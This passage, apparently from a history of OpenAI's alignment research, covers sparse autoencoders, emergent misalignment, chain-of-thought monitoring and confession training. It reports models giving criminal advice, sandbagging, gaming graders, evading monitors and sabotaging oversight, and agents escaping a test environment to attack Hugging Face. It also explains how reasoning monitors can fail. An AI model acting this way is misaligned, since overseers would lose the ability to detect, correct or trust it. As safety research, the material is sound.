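Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 used these neurons for the concepts in their explanations. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced one neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt. If GPT-2 used the neuron to represent the year, its answer should have changed to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that GPT-2 used the neurons this way. A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting the model's output, so an explanation that fits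 its activity may not help predict the model's behavior.

Single neurons may be the wrong unit to explain. Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could explain well, and in the tenth layer these scored 0.718 on average. That score somewhat overstates how well the method works, since the search adjusted each combination to raise its score. OpenAI moved on to combinations, but some researchers have continued to study single neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026), for example, uses several AI agents to explain neurons that respond to more than one concept.

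### Sparse autoencoders

At any point in the network, the model's activity on a token is a vector, or long list of numbers. Many concepts share the same numbers, but only a few concepts matter for any one passage. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in the space of possible vectors and ideally stands for one concept.

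*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train very large sparse autoencoders. Leo Gao had also led the 2022 study of reward models. The paper, which credits the Superalignment Interpretability team, came out in June 2024, after Leike and Sutskever had left.

Earlier autoencoders kept the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the training objective:

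loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the original vector, x̂ is the reconstruction and z lists the strength of every feature. The penalty λ‖z‖₁ grows with the total strength of the features. It needs careful tuning, and it makes even the right features come out too weak. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and set the number of active features directly:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

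The matrix W_enc gives each feature a strength, and TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. W_dec adds up the directions of the remaining features, and b is a constant vector. With k = 32, exactly 32 features describe each token. Training minimizes only ‖x − x̂‖². With the same number of active features, this method reconstructed x more accurately than earlier methods.

Large autoencoders also tend to have many dead features, which never activate. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in the researchers' tests, and an autoencoder from earlier work had only 12 million live features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues started training with the encoder as a mirror image of the decoder, and added a training objective that used dead features to model what the live ones had missed. In their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and was trained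 on GPT-4's activity on 40 billion tokens, only 7% were dead.

The reconstruction error fell predictably as the autoencoders grew. For GPT-4, with n features in total and k active at once, the researchers fitted a formula that works out to roughly

error = 0.61 · k^0.26 · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 log k) + 0.27 · k^−0.085

Always guessing the average vector would give an error of 1. With k = 32, each doubling of n cuts the first term by about 11%, while the second term stays at about 0.20. If the formula holds, about a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained however many features the autoencoder had. Gao and colleagues had not expected this limit, and suggested that some of the activity may be noise or may have a structure that a sum of features cannot capture. Larger models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

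### How good the features were

An autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error without learning useful features. With unlimited features, it could assign a separate one to every vector and reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues therefore used other measures of quality, testing them mostly on a small version of GPT-2.

The researchers checked whether the autoencoder had found concepts that people would expect, such as the sentiment of a text, by looking for the single feature that best predicted the labels in each of 61 datasets. They also tested whether simple text patterns could predict when a feature would be active. The score from the neuron project was too lenient for this, because the explanation "stop" had scored highly for a unit that responded only to phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". They also removed features one at a time to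 see how widely the model's predictions changed. Removing a feature had an effect equivalent to changing 10–14% of the possible next tokens, compared with 60% for removing one number from the original vector.

Autoencoders with more features generally did better on all of these. Allowing more features to be active at once made them harder to explain with text patterns but better at matching known concepts.

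The most informative test was to replace GPT-4's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue. Its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. By a measure common in earlier work, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activity altogether, which is so severe that almost any reconstruction looks good.

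The features miss some of what separates GPT-4 from a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so a safety check that relied on them could overlook a dangerous ability. One feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed, but many others had no clear pattern. OpenAI said in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid, and that mapping all the concepts in a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. The autoencoder also described only one point in the network, so it could not show how GPT-4 computed a feature or what later layers did with it.

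### Tracing emergent misalignment

A year later, the method helped explain why training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. Jan Betley and colleagues had discovered this effect and called it emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause inside the model.

They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than code could also cause broad misalignment. They generated sets of 6,000 questions in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, with either correct or incorrect answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Only the models trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting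 money. Subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously incorrect advice.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini when the grader rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is just a number and carries very little information about how to be malicious, Wang and colleagues suspected that the model already had some representation of malicious behavior that training could strengthen. The retrained o3-mini sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

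To find this representation in GPT-4o, they trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test prompts, then tried steering the model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activity as it generated text. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original GPT-4o misaligned and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

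The strongest feature responded to quotes from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text. Some of these characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens them and also brings out their other behavior. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since no single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model's behavior.

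### An early warning

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models in the study from the rest. The feature also rose before ordinary tests detected misalignment. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment first appeared in their tests at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code, but the feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also had a misalignment score of zero on the main test, though in other tests it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

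After training on just 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code showed almost no misalignment. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misalignment, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who checked only for malicious answers could therefore conclude that the model was fixed while it was still writing insecure code.

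OpenAI's interpretability researchers continued this work. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features with the opposite effect, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used autoencoder features to study what produces misaligned answers. Researchers outside the company have found similar features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time from models that had been well behaved. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated those features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

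Someone still has to work out what each feature means. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates a model's activity into text instead, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a 2026 research digest.

### Searching for bad behavior

OpenAI classed the automated search for bad behavior as robustness. The search can cover far more situations than human testers can, but it needs a way to recognize bad behavior.

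OpenAI has published similar work since the team ended. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used reasoning models to examine real conversations, and to detect and diagnose unanticipated failures from people's responses. This fills a gap in laboratory testing, where testers look mostly for problems they have already thought of. But the method finds failures after release and relies on users reacting to them, so it would probably miss a security hole hidden too well for the user to notice.

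A tool called LASER is meant to make safety evaluations more efficient. It combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating, according to OpenAI's alignment research blog.

### Training misaligned models on purpose

The stress test was the most distinctive part of the program, because researchers who deliberately introduce a form of misalignment know what their other methods should find. None of the Superalignment team's papers on weak supervision, critics, readable solutions and autoencoders included such a test of the whole process. The sneaky prover came closest, but it was deceptive only when instructed to be, and its main purpose was to train a better verifier.

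Wang and colleagues carried out part of this check in their 2025 study of emergent misalignment. They made dozens of models, some of them misaligned, and showed that they could identify the misaligned ones from one internal feature. But they had chosen the feature using some of the same models, and they called the study a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the misbehavior was, had prompts that reliably produced it, and could use another model to recognize it easily. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misalignment was probably among the largest changes in the model, whereas months of varied training would make a great many other changes too.

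In a harder test, the investigators do not know what is wrong with the model. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was a test of this kind, in which teams had to identify a hidden objective planted in a model. Their position was closer to that of a laboratory that has just trained an automated researcher and does not know whether anything is wrong with it.

Wang and colleagues took a step in this direction by repeating their search for suspicious features without the 44 test prompts, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had risen most, so an investigator who read all 100 might well have noticed them. Proving that a feature causes harm is harder, because steering can show this only if the investigator already has a way to elicit and measure the bad behavior. Wang and colleagues did not know how well their method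 would work without one.

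## Compute, resignations and the end of the team in 2024

The Superalignment team lost one of its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, about six months before OpenAI dissolved it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever posted on X that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and Altman soon had his job back. Sutskever and several other directors then left the board. According to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*, Altman wrote that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at the company.

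Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's anonymous sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it, contradicting some press reports that he was still leading the team remotely. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments about the team's computing power.

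### The resignations of May 2024

On May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade and wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned the same week and explained why on May 17, according to CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns*.

His explanation was much more critical. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, quote him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He ended by asking OpenAI's employees to change the culture.

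Bloomberg reported that day that OpenAI had dissolved the team. According to Kahn, the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them to other teams.

Sutskever gave a different kind of reason for leaving. In an October 2025 deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, he said that he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He had founded Safe Superintelligence soon after leaving. At the trial in 2026, he testified that the Superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Fortune (2024) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, as saying that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and people like Altman did not. Hinton did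 not work at OpenAI, so this is an outsider's interpretation.

Another witness, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell, testified that she learned only at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the team, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That date is hard to reconcile with the news reports published during the events of May 2024.

### What the team received

Leike confirmed a shortage of computing power in his posts but gave no numbers. The details come from people who spoke anonymously. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The company's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

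All of Kahn's half-dozen sources said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount of compute. Its share came from the regular budget, which the company reviewed quarterly. Between reviews, researchers could request extra capacity, called flex compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to OODA Loop's summary, a member of the team also told TechCrunch that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

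Five sources told Kahn that the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis, which would fit the loss of Sutskever's influence. But one said that the team had been short from the start. Both accounts may be true, but if the shortage existed even while Sutskever was there, his departure explains only part of it.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published the first specific figure: four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Team members believed that OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike, speaking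 on the record, called the effort "a pretty effective retention tool". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these passages in *OpenAI #16* (2026), and Tech Brew also reports the 1–2% figure. Some of the four people may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two articles may have fewer than ten separate sources between them.

### How 20% becomes a small share

The New Yorker's figure is a share of a growing total, while OpenAI had pledged a fixed amount. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

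To see how much the choice matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and its total doubled every year. The table shows how many units the effort would receive each year under each reading, with the share of OpenAI's total in parentheses.

| Year | OpenAI's total | 20% each year | 5% each year | Mostly in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
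| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (0.6%) | 17 (2.1%) |
| All four years | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 20 (1.3%) |

Even on the most generous reading, the effort's share of OpenAI's computing power falls from 20% to 2.5% as the rest of the company grows, though OpenAI takes none away. On that reading, the effort receives four times as much computing power over the whole period as on either of the others.

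The team existed for only ten months, all in the first year. A share of 1–2% is far too low for the first two readings in the example but would fit the third. Leaving most of the computing power until last would also have suited the program, which needed vast amounts only once it had an automated researcher to run, and Leike did not expect one until about mid-2026. The low share therefore does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The accounts of how its leaders handled the team's requests are stronger evidence. If they had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, they could have said so when Leike complained, but according to The New Yorker, Murati told him that the promise was unrealistic.

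### OpenAI's interpretation of the pledge

Five senators asked Altman in a U.S. Senate letter (2024), dated July 22, whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. The senators left out that the commitment covered only the computing resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

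Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its multi-year commitment, NDTV reported. He wrote that the commitment had always applied to safety work throughout the company, not to one team. Altman posted on August 1 that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company".

The July 2023 announcement partly supports them, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than safety. Safety research can also include keeping today's chatbot from helping someone write malware, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell its products. If such work counts toward the pledge, the company could meet it without spending anything extra on aligning superintelligence.

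Kwon did not say how much computing power OpenAI had devoted to safety research so far. Outsiders cannot work it out, because they do not know how much the company had secured by July 2023 or which projects it counts as safety research. The four years run until mid-2027, so in December 2026 OpenAI could still say it had time to deliver the rest.

### What the shortage may have cost

None of these accounts names an experiment the team had to abandon. Leike wrote only that it was getting harder to do "this crucial research". One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held up the team's "more ambitious ideas", and TechCrunch's source said it blocked the team's work.

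The stress test on deliberately misaligned models, which the team never published, is the most obvious example of work that a lack of computing power may have held back, but nobody has said on the record that this was the reason. The team also had little time, and for about half of its existence it had one leader instead of two. It did have enough computing power for some large experiments on GPT-4, including those on weak-to-strong generalization and sparse autoencoders. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the team would have achieved with more, or whether the company had good reasons for refusing it, such as a better use for the same chips in other safety work.

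The refusals weaken Leike's 2022 argument that a laboratory with automated researchers could move computing power to alignment whenever its safety methods fell behind. If the anonymous accounts are right, OpenAI turned down requests for much less computing power than it had publicly promised, when the team had no automated researcher to run. Once AI does the research, alignment will depend even more on computing power, and a safety team that cannot get enough of it will have no other way to speed up its work.

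### The case for spreading safety researchers across the company

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike for his work in a joint reply on X, which Kahn quotes. They wrote that the company had to keep raising the level of its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They said this would require "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make much stronger ones safe.

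There is a reasonable argument for testing current models more closely. Researchers can measure whether a safety method works on a model that exists, and Leike himself had said that the team's techniques needed to start working on some system before the final one. But this testing helps with the program's original problem, how to supervise work that people cannot judge, only if it also shows how to supervise later models.

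OpenAI said it had folded the team into its broader research organization. Several AI safety experts told The Information that this might be an improvement, because separating the team from other researchers could create an us-versus-them dynamic. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model may also learn about problems sooner and have more chance to influence the training.

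The Information also raised doubts about the new structure, which appeared to give Altman more direct power over safety work. OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board that month, but its members were Altman and three others from the same eight-person board. It was also unclear who would protect research with no immediate use. The teams that had taken over OpenAI's work on aligning current models needed that work for their products, but they had less reason to spend their budgets on aligning models that did not exist yet.

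### Where the researchers went

Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. Others left OpenAI over the summer, and *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists John Schulman, Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills, Jonathan Uesato, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Leike, Schulman and Wu had signed the August 2022 plan, and all three had left by late August 2024. Burns had been first author on OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization, Kirchner on its paper on readable solutions, and Bills on its paper on GPT-4's explanations of neurons.

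Goldman's main source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024. He said that about 30 people there had once worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. His count covers several teams, so it does not show how many of the roughly 25 people OpenAI reassigned in May had stayed. Kokotajlo said that some who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

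He described the departures as people "individually giving up" as the company became more commercial. He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, gave a different reason when he announced in August that he was also joining Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving.

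## OpenAI's alignment research after Superalignment, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI did not replace Superalignment with another program. Many teams now share the company's alignment research, as it explained in *Hello World*, the first post on a research blog it launched in late 2025. In *Announcing*, a forum post about the blog, a researcher who had joined OpenAI in January 2025 recalled finding more safety research there than expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog. Two job advertisements suggest how OpenAI has divided the work. The team described in *Researcher, Alignment Science* trains models to follow users' intent and to report their own failures honestly. The team described in *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* studies how people can supervise and correct increasingly intelligent systems, and works on tools such as OpenAI's automated code reviewer.

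OpenAI's alignment research changed mainly because of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, having used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers could now train a model to reason about rules before acting, and they could read its reasoning to monitor its behavior.

### Teaching a model the rules

InstructGPT had to infer OpenAI's guidelines from contractors' comparisons of answers. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers by written principles, works in a similar way, since the principles affect the labels but the model in training does not receive them. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presented a method that teaches the model the text of the rules:

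1. Researchers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it prompts that raise safety questions, along with the relevant rules. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer. A reward model with access to the rules filters out poor examples.
3. They delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them without seeing them.
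4. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning, with the same reward model supplying the reward.

People write the rules but do not have to label answers. In one example, a user asked o1 for a payment method that would keep the police from tracing a pornography website. The user had disguised the request with a simple letter cipher and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, identified the disguise, and recalled the rule against helping people break the law. It then refused.

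A model can fail by complying with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, and reducing one often increases the other. OpenAI found that o1 did better on both counts than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also scored close to the maximum on many of the company's hardest safety tests, and its good behavior carried over to situations unlike those in its training. But o1 was also a new kind of model with stronger reasoning, so comparing it with GPT-4o cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning the rules.

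Deliberative alignment works when a grader can tell from an answer whether the model broke a rule. It does little for the reviewer who cannot find the hole in the codebase, because a grader that also misses the hole will reward the program anyway. Even in the cases it was designed for, the method leaves some unsafe behavior, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the base model.

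In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that rewarding models for following a written specification is very effective on average but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. His example was an incident that summer in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

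### The safety statement of 2025

By early March 2025, OpenAI had published a new account of its general approach, *How we think about safety and alignment*. Its main principle was iterative deployment: releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next one. OpenAI also proposed combining many safeguards, so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed.

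OpenAI kept much of its earlier plans. It still wanted methods that improve as models become more capable, still listed scalable oversight among them, and cited its work on AI-written critiques. It still believed that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, but said this was "not yet proven". One new idea was to improve alignment directly by devoting computing power to it, for instance by keeping the reward model strong relative to the model it trains.

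However, the statement does not mention an automated alignment researcher, the four-year deadline or the 20% pledge. It also leaves out the stress test on deliberately misaligned models and interpretability, which OpenAI had called underfunded in 2022 and made one of its two means of validation in 2023. In 2022, Vojta Kovarik had asked OpenAI for predictions that could reveal whether its plan was failing. The deadline set in 2023 was the closest the company had come to providing such a prediction. The 2025 principles contain nothing similar, so a company can follow them for years without learning whether it is on course to align superintelligence.

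Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, approved of most of the statement but objected to its account of OpenAI's past. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, and that this was why it had been so cautious about releasing GPT-2 in 2019. Brundage, who had worked on that release, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned, and that none of this assumed a sudden jump (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release. The account also fits poorly with the August 2022 plan, in which OpenAI already expected fairly continuous progress toward AGI.

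Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised a more basic problem with iterative deployment. He told Nolan that it works best when developers release models often and change little each time, but that OpenAI's next system might differ greatly from its last. The company did say that it might restrict models too risky for general release to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. A commenter on the forum post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* took this as a move toward AI control, which aims to get useful work from a model safely even if it is misaligned.

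### Reading the reasoning

Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a trained model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki therefore considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves. Interpretability was supposed to provide part of this ability, and OpenAI's researchers continued to develop sparse autoencoders, but the company's "primary bet" became chain-of-thought monitoring. Another model, the monitor, checks the model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

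Suppose a model finds a security hole in its program but leaves it open because closing it would make a test fail. The reviewer sees a program that passes every test, but a monitor may be able to find the decision in the model's chain of thought. If the reward depended only on the finished program, the model gained nothing by leaving the decision out of its chain of thought. If developers had also penalized thoughts about leaving holes open, the model could have earned a higher reward either by closing the hole or by leaving it open without writing about it.

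OpenAI therefore tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself. According to Pachocki, the same concern was the main reason OpenAI hid o1-preview's chain of thought from users, since he expected that showing it would create pressure to make it look good. A secondary reason was to stop other companies from training their models on it. Deliberative alignment is a partial exception to the rule against rewarding or punishing reasoning, since its fine-tuning stage trains the model on chains of thought that discuss safety policies.

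OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives a further reason to expect the reasoning to be informative. Reinforcement learning favors chains of thought that help the model reach a good answer, so they should contain the thinking that the answer depends on. This does not apply to bad behavior that requires no thinking. For example, a model that habitually writes insecure code may do so without mentioning it.

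OpenAI measures monitorability, or how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behavior, rather than whether the written reasoning matches everything the model computes. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a monitor does not need a complete record. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows the answer can still follow.

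### What the 2025 tests found

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 environments. Some test whether a monitor can tell which steps a model took to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions. Others test whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. A third kind changes the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.

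For the third kind, the researchers run each question 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and estimate

effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is how often the model gives a certain answer with the change and p₀ is how often it does so without it. If a hint raises the rate from 20% to 80% (numbers made up for illustration), the effect is 60 percentage points. The hint then accounts for about three quarters of the cases in which the model gave that answer, and these are the cases the monitor should catch.

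In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs hardly changed monitorability. Giving the monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it couldn't, so a weaker but trusted model might be able to oversee a stronger one by using more computing power.

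Asking the model afterward whether it had done anything "sketchy" also helped. Its reasoning about this question was more revealing than its reply, so the replies alone would have been misleading.

Larger models were harder to monitor, because a larger model can do more of its thinking internally for each token it writes. OpenAI found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can perform about as well as a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. Competing laboratories have a reason to avoid this "monitorability tax", as they do other safety burdens.

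Monitors did very poorly on one of the tests, in which they had to judge whether the model was reasoning to please the user. OpenAI also acknowledged that two training runs are too few to show that longer ones would be safe.

Monitorability was also difficult to measure. In one training run, it seemed to fall late in training on a test for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so there was little left to detect. When the true effect is zero, random variation still makes about half of the estimates positive, and the original method kept all the positive ones. The new method uses 60% of the test runs to select questions with a clear effect and the rest to measure monitorability. After this correction, the test no longer produced a reliable score for the later part of training, and the apparent decline disappeared.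 OpenAI promised to publish monitorability results with its future reasoning models for as long as its safety strategy relied on those results.

### Why monitoring is becoming less reliable

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Its model card reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. At most output lengths, the model was significantly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 6, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons.

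The boundary between a model's reasoning and its other output has become blurred. Models like o1-preview reasoned and then answered. Newer models also use tools and communicate with people and other AI systems while they reason. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, and training on the supervised messages may affect how the model reasons between them.

Models are also getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it. OpenAI had earlier welcomed their weakness at this in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

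His last reason is that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. This is probably the hardest to fix. Developers can redesign the boundary between reasoning and communication, but they can't easily give up better pretraining. If a model can plan a deception without writing anything down, there is no written reasoning to monitor.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra was milder. In *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company wrote that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the models to evade them. It found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggested that evasion might be limited to tasks requiring little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. This is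 reassuring about the behavior OpenAI tested, but weaker monitoring also makes the company less likely to notice problems that its tests did not cover.

In 2022, John Wentworth had worried about faked reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring avoids this problem only while the model needs the written reasoning to do the task and has no reason to disguise it. Astra weakened confidence in both conditions. Pachocki hopes further research can restore some monitorability, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

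### Confessions

One remedy Pachocki wants to develop is training models to report their own misbehavior. OpenAI presented this method in December 2025 in *How confessions can keep language models honest*. After answering, the model receives a request for a confession, in which it lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it complied with each one, and mentions any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

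But the model could also try to fool the grader that scores its confession. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward. Suppose a genuine attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training then favors the trick. Now suppose a false confession also fools its grader 50% of the time. An honest confession still earns more reward on average if the grader accepts it more than 50% of the time, which should be easy because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated. Checking one admitted fault is also easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

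An experiment supported this. A model was trained to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weak model that was bad at counting graded it. The model in training learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words, and the grader's judgments of the answers became less accurate. The same grader scored the confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

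OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. The average probability that the model broke an instruction and did not admit it was 4.4%. This seems to be out of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of them, for example, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

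Most of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This limits how much confessions can help with the codebase, because a model might admit to a hole it left knowingly but cannot report one it overlooked. On the sandbagging test, training appeared to make confessions worse. The model admitted to giving wrong answers but often left out its motive, which was that developers would not release a model that scored above 50%. A reviewer would need to know this motive to recognize the behavior as dangerous.

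Unlike chain-of-thought monitoring, confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they might remain useful if chains of thought become uninformative. But they cover only what developers think to ask about, while a chain of thought can reveal a problem nobody expected. Barak and colleagues also gave monitors confessions, either alongside the reasoning or in place of it. This improved the results on some tests, but in many cases confessions were less useful than the reasoning.

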